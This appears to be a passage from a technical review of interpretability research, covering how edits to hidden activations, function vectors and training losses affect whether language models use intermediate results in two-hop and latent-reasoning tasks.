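Here μ is the average activation for a state, and P removes everything outside the register. The edit doesn't change the text. In the example, the model's output still reads −k, but the activation at that point now represents k.

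The score compares how often the next bit fits each of the two states:

selectivity = P(next bit fits the edited state) − P(next bit fits the original state)

After edits to the register, the next bit matched the edited state in 80% of cases in the quaternion version and 91% in the dihedral version. Edits in random subspaces, or in directions orthogonal to the register, produced a match about 2% of the time. Selectivity was 0.595 and 0.825, respectively, for the quaternion and dihedral versions.

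Two controls test whether the edit gives the model a state to compute from or just an answer to output. The first keeps the edited state fixed and checks whether the model's next bit fits the move in the prompt or a different move, as in the two rows of the table. The bit fit the move in the prompt by a margin of 57 percentage points in the quaternion version and 68 in the dihedral version.

The second control inserts a real activation from another run, chosen so that the next step in that run conflicts with the right answer in the current one. For example, the activation for k might come from a run where the next move was j, giving j × k = i, with a plus sign. We then put it in place of −k in a run where the next move is i. The model would write a plus if the activation carried over its old continuation, but a minus if it carried over only the state, because i × k = −j. The model followed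 the current move in 80% of quaternion cases and 90% of dihedral ones.

This is good evidence that the model computes from the edited state. But the hidden bit has only two values, and flipping the current bit always flips the next one, so an edit that reversed the result of the next step would produce the same answers as an edit that changed the state. Such a reversal seems unlikely, because Shih and colleagues calculated the edit from the current state, without using the next move. A task where the edited part could take many values would be a stricter test.

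They repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B, where the next bit fitted the edited state in 93% and 94% of cases, and both controls gave margins of at least 84 points. They also ran it while Qwen wrote its own list of states, keeping only the runs that were correct up to the edit. The next bit then fitted the edited state in 90% of dihedral cases and 66% of quaternion cases, the latter below the 70% threshold for success they had set in advance. The final answer followed the edited state in 85% of dihedral cases and 72% of quaternion cases. The later states add little evidence about the register, because by then the model had written the changed state in its own text and could continue from there.

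In the register task, a probe could read the current bit perfectly both in Qwen before any training on the task and in a version trained to give only final answers, because the bit was written in the text. Yet the same edit left both models at chance. Being able to read the bit therefore wasn't enough for the edit to work, but this doesn't show that the models ignored the bit, since they may not have been able to compute the next state at all.

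### How the edit reaches the next state

Shih and colleagues then blocked individual attention links to see which ones carry the edit's effect forward. In the quaternion version, one link in layer 22 stood out, running from the current bit to the position where the model predicts the next one. Blocking it reduced the selectivity by 94%, from 0.595 to 0.035. Blocking a similar link from the visible part made almost no difference.

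The 94% overstates this link's importance. A selectivity of zero means that the answers are split evenly between the two states, whereas an edit with no effect would score about −0.96, as the random edits did. With the link blocked, about 52% of answers still fitted the edited state. Shih and colleagues report that the model was still 82% accurate when the link was blocked and no edit was made, so blocking the link doesn't simply make the model guess. Some of the edit's effect must therefore reach the next state by another route.

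In the dihedral version, the same link accounted for only 24% of the selectivity. Blocking four links together removed 69% on average, much more than most random sets of four did. Yet the register was tiny in both versions, since changing the bit took only one direction in the quaternion version and two in the dihedral one. So a model can store a value compactly and still read it through several routes.

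These results concern a state that the model writes down and that Shih and colleagues trained it to continue from, whereas Quirke tried to change an unwritten plus or minus. Few tasks also have such a clear rule for the next step. In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) try to get around the lack of a clear rule by comparing how internal states affect many different later operations, which they choose only after the state has formed.

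### What a function vector does

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, build the vector for a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, in four steps:

1. Give the model prompts with examples of the task, such as "hot: cold, big: small, wet:", and average each attention head's output at the last token.
2. Make a second set of prompts with the answers shuffled among the examples, so that the task is no longer clear.
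3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts, replace one head's output at a time with its average from step 1, and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes.
4. Add together the average outputs of the heads that helped most. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues used ten heads.

Adding the resulting vector to GPT-J's activations raised its average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% when the prompt contained no examples. Adding it in the last layers had a much smaller effect, which suggests that later layers have to process the vector.

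Todd and colleagues also checked whether the vectors just favor likely answers. The vector for capital cities, read through the output layer, favors city names such as Moscow, Bangkok and Paris. They built new vectors that favored the same top 100 words as the originals. The new vector reached 4.8% accuracy on opposites, compared with 48.2% for the original, and 58.1% on capitals, compared with 83.2%. So favoring city names could explain much of the effect for capitals, but favoring particular words explains very little of the effect for opposites.

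### Do function vectors change the same state?

Shih and colleagues tried this kind of steering on the quaternion task. They used the outputs of five attention heads to build a vector for changing the hidden bit and added it at eight times its original strength. The model then gave the next bit that fit the changed state in 64.3% of new cases, not far below the 80% for the register edit.

The two edits differ considerably inside the model. Their cosine similarity is 0.254, and the function vector's edit is 2.19 times as long as the other. Only 5.7–13.4% of the function vector edit's energy (its squared length) lies in the register. Shih and colleagues conclude that the function vector isn't a direct edit to the register.

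But the function vector might still work partly by changing the register. A random vector would have only about 0.4% of its energy in the register, which has 16 of the 3,584 dimensions. The function vector is also much longer than the register edit, so even a small share of it can be a large change. Multiplying 2.19 by 0.254 gives about 0.56, so the function vector moves the activation a little over half as far along the direction of the register edit as the edit itself does. That is just past the midpoint between the averages for the two states. These are typical values and the calculation is rough. Removing the part of the function vector that lies in the register and testing what remains would check this more directly.

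### Do function vectors recreate a natural activation?

Function vectors may work by putting the model in the state it would have reached if the prompt had made the task clear. Shih and colleagues call this the correspondence hypothesis. It predicts that replacing an unclear prompt's activation with one from a clear prompt should work, and that the vector should work when it is no larger than the difference between those two activations.

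They tested both predictions on changing verbs to the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. In each case, they had already picked a layer and strength at which the function vector worked well. The clear prompts had ten correct examples, and the unclear ones had the same examples with the answers shuffled.

They measured how much each edit increased the right answer's lead over a wrong one. For comparison, they replaced the last token's activation with the one from the clear prompt at the chosen layer and every layer after it, which made the model prefer the right answer on all 64 test prompts. The table gives that edit a score of 1, and 0 means no improvement:

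| Edit to the unclear prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Clear prompt's activation, chosen layer and all later ones | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clear prompt's activation, chosen layer only | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Function vector, full strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Function vector for the other task, same size as the first | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random direction, same size | 0.18 | −0.32 |

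Both predictions failed. The function vectors worked only at full strength, which was 77 times the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. In Qwen, the Spanish-translation vector helped with the past tense more than the past-tense vector did. This may be partly because the wrong answer in each comparison came from the same set as the right one, for example another past-tense verb. Anything that made the model attend more to the verb in the question could therefore raise the score, even if it was unrelated to the past tense.

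In another test, Shih and colleagues added the function vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task, the task-specific effect should have remained. In all 14 cases, it disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network.

However, the layers Shih and colleagues chose weaken the case against the correspondence hypothesis. They took the function vectors from heads in layers 16–18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, but added them at layers 7 and 8. Those heads haven't yet written anything to the last token at that depth, even in a clear prompt, so it isn't surprising that the natural activation there has little effect. The result shows that the vector doesn't recreate what the model normally has at that layer, but the vector could still imitate something the model produces later,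 at another token, or across several layers.

Another experiment suggests that natural activations can set a task if they come from the right layer. In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) used prompts that demonstrate two-step tasks, such as finding a word's opposite and translating it into Spanish. They averaged the activation at the last token and inserted this average into prompts that had no examples and needed only one of the two steps. At the best of all the layers they tried, this single replacement recovered 66% of the accuracy gain that examples provide, over six such tasks in Llama-3.1-8B. The replacement might also have worked better because these prompts had no shuffled examples to interfere with the task.

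### Steering toward an answer the lens doesn't show

Steering can work even when the logit lens can't read the answer from a model's normal, unsteered activations. We might have expected the answer to be readable somewhere along the way if steering makes the model work toward it. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested function vectors for 12 tasks in six models and found 10 such cases among the 72 combinations of task and model. Nadaf had expected to find the opposite, cases where the lens could read the answer but steering failed, but there were only 3.

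The most striking case was naming capital cities in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering produced the right capital 88% of the time, but that capital was among the lens's top ten tokens for at most 5.6% of prompts at any layer. When Nadaf applied the lens to the steered activations, the figure reached only 7.8%.

This gap is probably due to how Nadaf scored the two methods. At the last layer, the logit lens shows the model's actual prediction for the next token, so if the steered model were about to write the capital 88% of the time, the lens would show it that often. But Nadaf counted steering as successful if the capital appeared anywhere in the next five tokens or so, and counted the lens as successful only if it showed the capital's first token immediately. A steered model that started a new line, or wrote "the city of Paris", would therefore pass the steering test but fail the lens test.

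The same problem could affect the largest gap, on naming the first letter of a word, where steering scored 96% and the lens 4.7%. Any output that contained the right letter counted as a success for steering, even if the model had only repeated the word.

Nadaf also trained a small nonlinear probe, which could read the answer in 5 of the 10 cases. No reader that Nadaf tried could find it in the other 5. Another result doesn't depend on comparing the two scores. Even when function vectors steered with over 90% accuracy, reading the vectors through the output layer gave mostly unrelated tokens. Correct answers averaged at most 3.5% of the top 50 tokens in any model. This supports Todd and colleagues' conclusion that a function vector can trigger an operation without specifying its possible answers, but it doesn't show whether the operation uses the intermediate step that a researcher wants to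 change.

### Adding two operations together

If function vectors really trigger operations, adding two of them might make a model perform both. Todd and colleagues tried a version of this with lists. To make GPT-J name the capital of the last country in a list, they combined three vectors:

capital of last = copy the last item + capital of first − copy the first item

The combined vector gave the right capital 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a function vector made directly from examples of the task and 32% for showing GPT-J ten examples in the prompt. But the same method reached only 7% when the task was to give the opposite of the last word, and 6% when it was to translate the last word into French.

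Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention*, added a vector for opposites to one for translation into French. They made each vector by adjusting it until Llama-3-8B gave the right answers to ten training examples, rather than by averaging activations. With both vectors added at layer 4, the model should turn "hot" into "froid", the French for "cold".

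The sum produced the expected word in 32.4% of cases, compared with 55.1% for a new vector trained on the combined task. Because there is often more than one acceptable answer, GPT-4 also judged the outputs, and it accepted 73.1% of those from the sum and 89.6% of those from the trained vector. For opposites in German, the sum produced the expected word in only 23.7% of cases.

These scores cover only the final word, and the model could reach "froid" in several ways. It could find "cold" and translate it, or translate "hot" as "chaud" and find the opposite in French. It might also go straight from "hot" to "froid". Adding two vectors gives the same sum in either order, so the sum doesn't specify which step comes first. The order doesn't change the answer for opposites and translation, but it would for arithmetic. Starting from 5, adding 10 and then doubling gives 30, while doubling first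 gives 20.

A model could sometimes get the right answer by doing only one of the operations. When Nguyen and colleagues added a synonym vector to a French translation vector, the sum produced the expected word in 64.4% of cases, although the synonym vector alone produced the expected synonym in only 34.9%. The French translation of a word is often also a translation of its synonym, so the model might have gotten many of these right by translating only the original word.

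Models sometimes perform only one of two operations when the prompt asks for both. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the models had to replace two words with their opposites and swap their order, so that "Rich Humble" became "Proud Poor". The prompts contained examples of each operation separately and of the two together. The more examples the models saw of one operation by itself, the more often they performed only that one. Liu and colleagues found this by comparing each output with the correct answer for each operation alone and for both together. The same check would make Nguyen and colleagues' results easier to interpret.

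### Does a correct combined answer mean two steps?

Even without steering, models seem to combine operations in more than one way. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave Llama 3 3B ten examples of a two-step task and read its activations with the logit lens. When the model had to find a word's opposite and translate it into Spanish, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word. When it had to give the birth year of a movie's director, the director's name did not appear, even when the year was correct. Across tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to how clearly the intermediate step appeared.

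The missing director doesn't prove that the model skipped that step, since the lens can miss information. But intermediate steps tended to be missing when a single fixed shift could take the model's representation of the question close to that of the final answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that in these cases the model may have learned a direct link from the question to the answer.

There is also some evidence that the model uses the intermediate word when it translates a word's opposite. Khandelwal and Pavlick took an activation from a prompt for the German translation of one word's opposite and put it into a prompt for the Spanish translation of a different word's opposite. If the activation held only the first word's opposite in English, the model should translate that opposite into Spanish. The score for its Spanish translation rose by 0.20, but the score for its German translation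 rose by 0.24. So the model can use the inserted opposite when prompted for Spanish, but the activation also seems to carry the request for German or the German word itself.

Yang and colleagues found signs of two stages by blocking the model's access to the examples from a certain layer onward. In one type of task, the model had to find a word's opposite and capitalize it, so "fast" should become "Slow". If they blocked access early enough, the model could answer "slow", without the capital letter. When they blocked it a few layers later, the model gave the full answer. This suggests that the model picks up the two instructions at different depths, but it doesn't show that the second operation uses the result of the first.

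These experiments make it plausible that the added vectors for opposites and French also work in two stages, but Nguyen and colleagues' scores can't confirm it. A direct test would be to replace the model's internal "cold" with another word, such as "small", while both vectors are active. If the model translates the opposite it has found, its answer should change from "froid" to "petit".

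## Does training an intermediate result into the activations make the next step read it?

Training can make the next step read an intermediate result, but only if the model learns to represent the result in a form that later layers already use. In the most direct comparison so far, training a model to make an unstated bridge entity readable as a word did not improve its answers. Its accuracy more than doubled when it was instead trained to represent the entity as it does after reading the entity's name. This training changes the weights, so the model produces the new activations by itself, whereas steering edits activations during a run.

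### Facts a model can state but not combine

Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a small set of examples) can teach a model two facts that it then fails to combine. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in.

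The experiment used 693 such pairs of invented facts. For 450 of them, the training data also contained the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps, so the models had a chance to learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts. On two-hop questions about those 243, the models did well when they could write out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

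This failure is often called the two-hop curse. It doesn't affect every kind of fact, since models can often combine facts they know from pretraining. Balesni and colleagues also tested whether Llama could combine a newly taught fact with one it knew from pretraining. For example, they taught it that the favorite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, a fictional person, is Scala, and relied on it already knowing who created Scala. Across 17 sets of facts like this, Llama correctly answered about 20% of two-hop questions without written steps, though it knew the second fact about 65% of the time.

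Balesni and colleagues suspect that the two facts involve different forms of the bridge entity. Learning that Russ is married to Hay teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning where Hay was born teaches it to respond to "Hay" as an input. A two-hop question requires the model to use the first step's output as the second step's input, but the activation that makes it write "Hay" may not let it look up Hay's birthplace. Writing the name out avoids this problem because the model then reads it back as ordinary text.

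### Training the bridge to be readable

If the model isn't finding the bridge, training could push it to do so. Balesni and colleagues added an extra loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce, to the usual one for predicting text. They applied it to the activation *h* at layer 10 of Llama's 32 layers, at the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge ("Russ's spouse", for example). They tried two versions:

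logit-lens loss = −log p(bridge), where p = softmax(W × norm(h))

embed-lens loss = 1 − cosine similarity(h, E(bridge))

Here W is the model's output layer, and E(bridge) is the model's input vector for the bridge's name. The first loss is low when the logit lens decodes the bridge's name from the activation. The second is low when the activation points in the same direction as E(bridge).

Neither loss helped the model answer two-hop questions without written steps. The bridge did not become readable in the test questions, so this doesn't show that a readable bridge is useless. The extra losses fell to zero on the training questions. On the test questions, the logit-lens loss stayed near 10, which corresponds to giving the right name a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the cosine similarity stayed near 0.2, where 1 would be perfect. The model seems to have memorized the training bridges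 without learning to find new ones.

Balesni and colleagues also point out that these losses reward the model for finding the bridge but not for using it. They suggest a loss that makes the final answer depend more strongly on the bridge's activation, but they didn't try it because it would be difficult to compute for large models.

### Where later layers read the bridge

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) studied questions that depend on two facts, the first taught by fine-tuning and the second learned earlier. In one example, Shi fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the false fact that the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia, then asked for the official language of her country of citizenship. The answer should now be Latvian, but the model answered "Latvia".

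Shi tested three models on 213 questions like this. After fine-tuning, the models recalled the new facts 97–100% of the time, and the original models knew 86–91% of the second facts. Yet the fine-tuned models answered only 30% of the two-hop questions correctly.

To find out when a model needs the bridge, Shi recorded its activation at the end of a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan". Without fine-tuning the model, Shi then inserted this activation into a two-hop question at the last token of the phrase describing the country, one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, inserting it at a layer between 2 and 10 raised accuracy from 6% to as much as 20%, compared with 34% when the question named the country. Inserting it in late layers didn't help, presumably because the model had already begun to look up the second fact.

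Shi then blocked attention to the bridge token from a chosen layer upward to find the point where the model no longer needs it. The model kept 86% of its right answers when the block started at layer 22, and 99% when it started at layer 24. Shi calls the range of layers in which the model uses the bridge the "reading window".

The window doesn't account for every right answer. Even when Shi blocked attention to the token from early layers onward, the three models lost only 40–48% of their right answers. For the answers they still got right, the models may have found the bridge at an earlier token or answered without it.

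The next question is what fine-tuning does to the bridge inside this window. Shi compared its activation *h* in a test question with the activation *e* that the original model has after reading the new entity's name in the neutral sentence:

distance = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

The distance is 0 if the two are identical. If *e* were (3, 4) and *h* were (0, 4), it would be 9/25, or 0.36. At layer 24, the median distance was 0.70 before fine-tuning and 0.79 afterward, so learning the new fact did not move the bridge toward the new entity. In most questions, the bridge was still closer to the old entity, such as Russia, than to the new one.

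Replacing that one activation corrected many answers. When Shi overwrote the bridge with the original model's activation for the new entity, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions rose from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to 54–55%. With the activation for the old entity or an unrelated entity, accuracy was at most 20%.

This is good evidence that the model can compute from the bridge. The inserted activation comes from a sentence that contains no question, so the model still has to select the fact that answers the question, as it did when Gurnee and colleagues swapped France for China.

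### Training the bridge to match what the model reads

Shi then trained the model to produce this activation by itself. The method, called LEGIBLE, adds the following loss for phrases that describe the bridge, such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya":

L_read = ‖h(phrase) − e(new entity)‖² / ‖e(new entity)‖²

This is the same distance as before, so training moves the bridge toward the activation the original model has when it reads "Latvia". The full loss is

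L = L_LM + 3 × (L_read + L_keep)

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the text of the new fact. L_keep penalizes changes to the activations for three other people's countries, so that the model doesn't start treating other skaters as Latvian. In Qwen2.5-7B, Shi applied both extra terms at layer 24, where the reading window ends. The training data contained no two-hop questions.

Shi also trained the model with Balesni and colleagues' two losses. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the 213 questions:

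| Training | What the bridge should resemble | Accuracy | Accuracy, strict scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, tested on the original facts | – | 54% | 35% |
| Fine-tuning only | – | 30% | 15% |
| Fine-tuning with logit-lens loss | An activation that predicts the entity's name | 29% | 17% |
| Fine-tuning with embed-lens loss | The name's input vector | 26% | 14% |
| LEGIBLE | The activation after reading the name | 71% | 50% |

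The usual scoring accepts the right answer anywhere in a short output, so a model could name Latvia first and then give its language, which would be a written reasoning step. Strict scoring prevents this by rejecting any output that names the bridge or the old answer and requiring the right answer in the first clause. All the scores are lower this way, but LEGIBLE still scores highest. It also did best in the other two models, with 62% and 63% under the usual scoring, compared with 30% for fine-tuning alone.

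The comparison with the readability losses has the same weakness as the original experiment, because Shi doesn't report how often the logit lens could read the bridge in the test questions. The closest thing to a check is the result on 53 questions that contain the exact wording of a phrase LEGIBLE was trained on. If the other losses used the same phrases, their bridges should have been most readable in these questions. Yet accuracy was 23% with the logit-lens loss, 26% with the embed-lens loss and 26% with fine-tuning alone, compared with 75% for LEGIBLE. Changing the strength of the readability losses didn't help on a separate set of questions either.

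Shi tested whether models trained this way depend on the bridge by putting the old entity's activation back into it. Accuracy in the three models fell from 51–53% to 12–31%. This result and the earlier repair make it likely that LEGIBLE works because the model looks up the second fact from the new bridge.

The model does better with newly taught facts (71%) than with facts it already knew (54%). Shi suggests this is because the model also holds many of its own facts in a form suited to stating them. To test this, Shi used LEGIBLE to retrain Qwen2.5-7B on facts it already knew, then asked two-hop questions whose second relation never appeared in the training. Accuracy rose from 75% to 89%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same text reduced it to 57%. Memorized links from a person to one particular answer couldn't explain the gain, because the new questions asked for different answers.

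In the same part of the study, the logit lens almost never showed the bridge, even though the model sometimes answered correctly. For questions about a book's author, the author's name was among the lens's top ten tokens in at most 0.1% of cases at any layer from 8 to 26. The model still answered 27% of these questions correctly, and 39% after Shi inserted the model's activation for the author. Some of the 27% could come from shortcuts, but the improvement shows that the model can use an author's representation at a position where the lens almost never finds one in normal runs.

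LEGIBLE also helped on two-hop questions based on Balesni and colleagues' facts about fictional people and real things. With LEGIBLE, Qwen2.5-7B answered 41% correctly, compared with 11% after ordinary fine-tuning and 20% with the better readability loss. It answered 66% correctly when the question named the real thing directly.

### Does the rule explain other methods?

Shi proposes a general rule, the read–write contract: writing a fact into a model must produce the representation that later computation reads. On its own, this is close to a truism, because we could say that any successful method produced the right representation. The rule becomes testable when we specify that representation in advance. Shi proposes the activation the original model has when it processes the entity's name.

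The cleanest test changes only LEGIBLE's target. When Shi trained the bridge toward the entity's vector in the output layer, accuracy was only 22–23% across the three models. Training it toward the entity's input vector gave 25–27%, and training it toward the activation for an unrelated entity gave 15–23%.

Another target came from a prompt that states the entity's name and then sets the model up to repeat it. The model is about to write the name there in 99–100% of cases, so the activation is highly readable as a word. This target worked well, with 67% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B, so an activation can be both readable as a word and useful to later layers. The output-layer vector seems to lack the other information the model has after reading the name.

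For each trained model, Shi also measured the share of the reading window in which the bridge was closer to the new entity than to the old one. Across 18 versions of Qwen2.5-7B, this share had a correlation of 0.95 with two-hop accuracy. The correlation overstates the evidence, because many of these versions were trained using LEGIBLE with a different strength or target, and the measure is very close to what LEGIBLE trains for.

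AlphaEdit is a more independent test because it doesn't target the bridge. It changes weights in early layers so that the subject's name leads to the new fact. After this edit, the bridge was closer to the new entity in 68% of the window, and the model answered 53% of the questions correctly. A weak version of LEGIBLE had almost the same values, 67% and 51%. So two different methods gave similar accuracy when they moved the bridge by a similar amount.

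The results in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) fit the rule less well. They taught models biomedical and academic facts, such as which gene is expressed in embryos and which drug targets that gene. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B recalled 99.6% of the biomedical facts but answered only 12.4% of the two-hop questions that combined them. Copying the activation at the subject's name from one layer to another raised this to 50.4% with the best choice of layers. Using an activation from an unrelated fact instead gave 19.4%.

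This is similar to Biran and colleagues' back-patching, and it suggests that the model has useful information in layers where the second step can't use it. Dai and colleagues therefore added a loss that trains the middle-layer activation at the subject's name to resemble the one in a later layer. Compared with fine-tuning alone, this nearly doubled accuracy on two-hop questions in two smaller Qwen models and improved it by about 20% in two Llama models.

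In Shi's comparison, training with the same loss scored only 23%, below ordinary fine-tuning. It also damaged unrelated knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B then answered only 55% of the unrelated questions it had known, compared with 83% after ordinary fine-tuning, and Llama answered only 7%. The low score may therefore reflect an unsuitable training setup more than a wrong target. Dai and colleagues' results suggest that a model's late activations can sometimes be useful targets, even though they differ from the activations it has after simply reading the entity's name.

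### Better answers without using the bridge

A model can also get better at two-hop questions by learning to answer them without using the bridge entity. The clearest example comes from small models trained from scratch in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025). The models learned facts of the form "*a* and relation *r*₁ lead to *b*" and "*b* and relation *r*₂ lead to *c*", then had to answer two-hop questions that gave *a*, *r*₁ and *r*₂.

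In this training data, *b* appears as an answer in the first kind of fact and as part of the question in the second. The model can fit all the facts even if the activation that leads it to write *b* has nothing in common with the one it has after reading *b*. Lin and colleagues confirmed this by replacing *b* in "*b*, *r*₂" with the activation from the end of "*a*, *r*₁". If that activation had worked as *b*, the models would have answered *c*, but they failed completely.

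The remedy is to add training examples in which the model reads *b* and must repeat it, which Lin and colleagues call an identity bridge. With these examples, several kinds of transformer answered nearly all the two-hop questions in the simplest setting without having trained on any.

This looks as though the models had learned to pass *b* from the first step to the second. But the same training also works in a model that has no second step. Its output is just a sum of scores, one set for each token in the question:

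score of an answer = score from *a* + score from *r*₁ + score from *r*₂

Suppose *a* is Russ, the relations are "spouse" and "birthplace", and the model has learned these scores (the numbers are only for illustration):

| Token in the question | Score for "Hay" | Score for "Showing" | Score for another city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russ | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| spouse | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| birthplace | −4 | 4 | 4 |
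| Total | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The model correctly answers "Showing" without looking up where Hay was born. "Birthplace" favors cities in general, and "Russ" slightly favors Showing over other cities. Lin and colleagues call this a shortcut because the answer depends on a direct link from the subject.

Repeating *b* helps to create that link. When the model reads "Hay", it learns to raise the scores of "Hay", because of the repetition, and "Showing", because of the birthplace fact. It also learns to raise the score of "Hay" when it reads "Russ". Gradient descent tends toward solutions that reuse the same pattern, so reading "Russ" also partly raises the score of "Showing". In matrix terms, training favors a table of scores with a small nuclear norm, which usually means one built from few distinct patterns. Lin and colleagues proved that, with enough entities, the best solution of this kind answers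 every two-hop question correctly when the training includes repetition, and fails without it. The proof covers only this simple model, with one relation for each step.

The shortcut becomes less useful when a subject has several relations. If Russ also has a boss and a neighbor, each born in a different city, a direct link from Russ to all three cities isn't enough to pick out the one the question asks for. As Lin and colleagues increased the number of first relations from one to nine, accuracy fell in both the simple model and the ordinary GPT-2-style transformer. The shared drop suggests, but doesn't prove, that the transformer relied on a similar shortcut.

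Stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights, or smaller starting weights restored much of the lost accuracy. These changes also brought the activation for "*a*, *r*₁" closer to the one for *b*. We would expect this if the models had begun to use the bridge, but two activations can be similar even if the second step uses neither.

Lin and colleagues also looked for direct links in pretrained language models that they had fine-tuned on separate facts. They left the first relation out of the question, for instance by asking in which city a novel was born rather than in which city the novel's author was born. When a model could answer the full question, it also tended to give the right city a high probability on the shortened one. The model may have used a direct link from the novel to the city, or it may have interpreted the question as being about the author and then retrieved the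 author's birthplace.

Higher accuracy after training therefore doesn't alone show that a model uses the bridge. Shi's results are more convincing because they include swaps of the bridge itself.

### A readable bridge and an unreachable second fact

Even if a model finds the bridge, the second fact may be stored in layers that have already run. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied this in an eight-layer transformer that they trained on 40,000 invented facts. They used 95% of these facts to build two-hop training questions and taught the other 5% only as single facts. They also trained a looped version, in which the top four layers have the same weights as the bottom four:

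| Facts that appeared in two-hop training questions | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 100% | 100% |
| Only the second | Over 80% | 97% |
| Only the first | Almost 0% | 97% |
| Neither | Almost 0% | 84% |

The standard model fails whenever it has learned the second fact only in isolation, even though the logit lens can decode the bridge by layer 5.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to where the model learns to look up facts. When it answers a one-hop question, the answer is already present by layer 5, and the layers above only have to turn it into an output. In a two-hop question, layer 5 holds the bridge, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact. They have learned to do this only for facts that appeared in two-hop training.

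Attention-blocking experiments support this account. Blocking the final token's attention to the entity's position in layers 6–8 barely affected one-hop accuracy, but blocking its attention to the bridge in the same layers reduced two-hop accuracy to nearly zero. Zhang and colleagues then trained only the upper layers on the missing facts, using activations for the entity and relation as input instead of words. This greatly improved accuracy on the two-hop questions the model had failed, without any new two-hop examples.

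The looped model doesn't need that extra training, because its upper layers have the same weights that look up facts in the lower ones. Sharing weights also changed how the model represents the bridge. In the standard model, the bridge's activation at layer 5 had a cosine similarity of about 0 with the layer 1 activation after the model reads the entity's name. In the looped model, the similarity was 0.81.

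AlphaEdit, which stores new facts in early layers, may have the same problem in a pretrained model. In Shi's tests, Qwen2.5-7B edited with AlphaEdit answered 58% of two-hop questions correctly when the new fact was the first hop, but only 9% when it was the second hop, whose subject the question never names.

Balesni and colleagues had already tried to put facts in the right order by training the first facts into layers 0–12 of Llama and the second facts into layers 12–24, but the model still answered two-hop questions at about chance. The training also made the model worse at recalling the separate facts, so it wasn't a clean test. Still, the result fits the idea that later layers need both the second fact and a bridge in a form they can use to look up that fact.

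Zhang and Chen (2026) tested the form of the intermediate result separately in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. Their model runs the same layers twice, so the second pass can look up every fact the first pass can. Between the passes, the model converts its prediction of the bridge into the input vector for that entity's name. When they trained the model only on answers, it reached 99% accuracy on two-hop questions about entities that had never served as a bridge in training.

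They then passed on the unconverted activation, scaled to the usual length of an input vector. The model still predicted the right bridge for at least 99.9% of the questions, but its accuracy on the answers fell to 2%. This is one of the clearest cases of a readable step that the next step can't use. The same model scored 92–94% on questions whose bridges had served as bridges in training, so it had learned to use the unconverted activations for those entities but not for others.

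Zhang and colleagues' looped model also passes on ordinary activations, yet it worked on new facts. One likely reason is that it trained on about seven two-hop questions per fact, compared with two in Zhang and Chen's main experiment. With more examples, a model may learn by itself to represent the bridge in a form that works for every entity.

The right form doesn't guarantee lasting success either. When Zhang and Chen trained their model to predict every word, as language models normally do, its accuracy on new bridges peaked at 78% on average, then fell to 49% at the end of training. The model still found the right bridge for most questions and recalled the separate facts perfectly. Giving it the correct bridge's input vector raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points, so most of the loss came from the second step.

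## Do models trained to reason in hidden steps use the steps that can be decoded?

Models trained to reason in hidden steps use some of the steps that can be decoded, mostly in arithmetic. In the clearest experiment, swapping a hidden intermediate value for another changed the model's answer to the one that follows from the new value in up to 90% of cases. The value could still be decoded at later steps, but swapping it there had almost no effect. On logic puzzles, these models often give the same answers without any hidden steps.

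### Passing on vectors instead of words

When a model writes out its reasoning, it converts its last-layer activation into a word and takes that word as its next input. In a latent chain of thought, the model skips the word and uses the activation directly as its next input. After a fixed number of these hidden steps, often six, it writes its answer in words. Each activation goes back in at the first layer, so the next step can use all the layers again.

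Suppose Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and we want to know how long she takes to solve 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written steps would be 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, gave this problem to a GPT-2 model trained to reason in vectors. When they read the vectors through the output layer, 30, 40 and 70 appeared in that order as top tokens.

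The model had learned this through Coconut, a method Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024. Training starts with written steps and replaces them with vectors one at a time, until the model answers questions without writing any steps.

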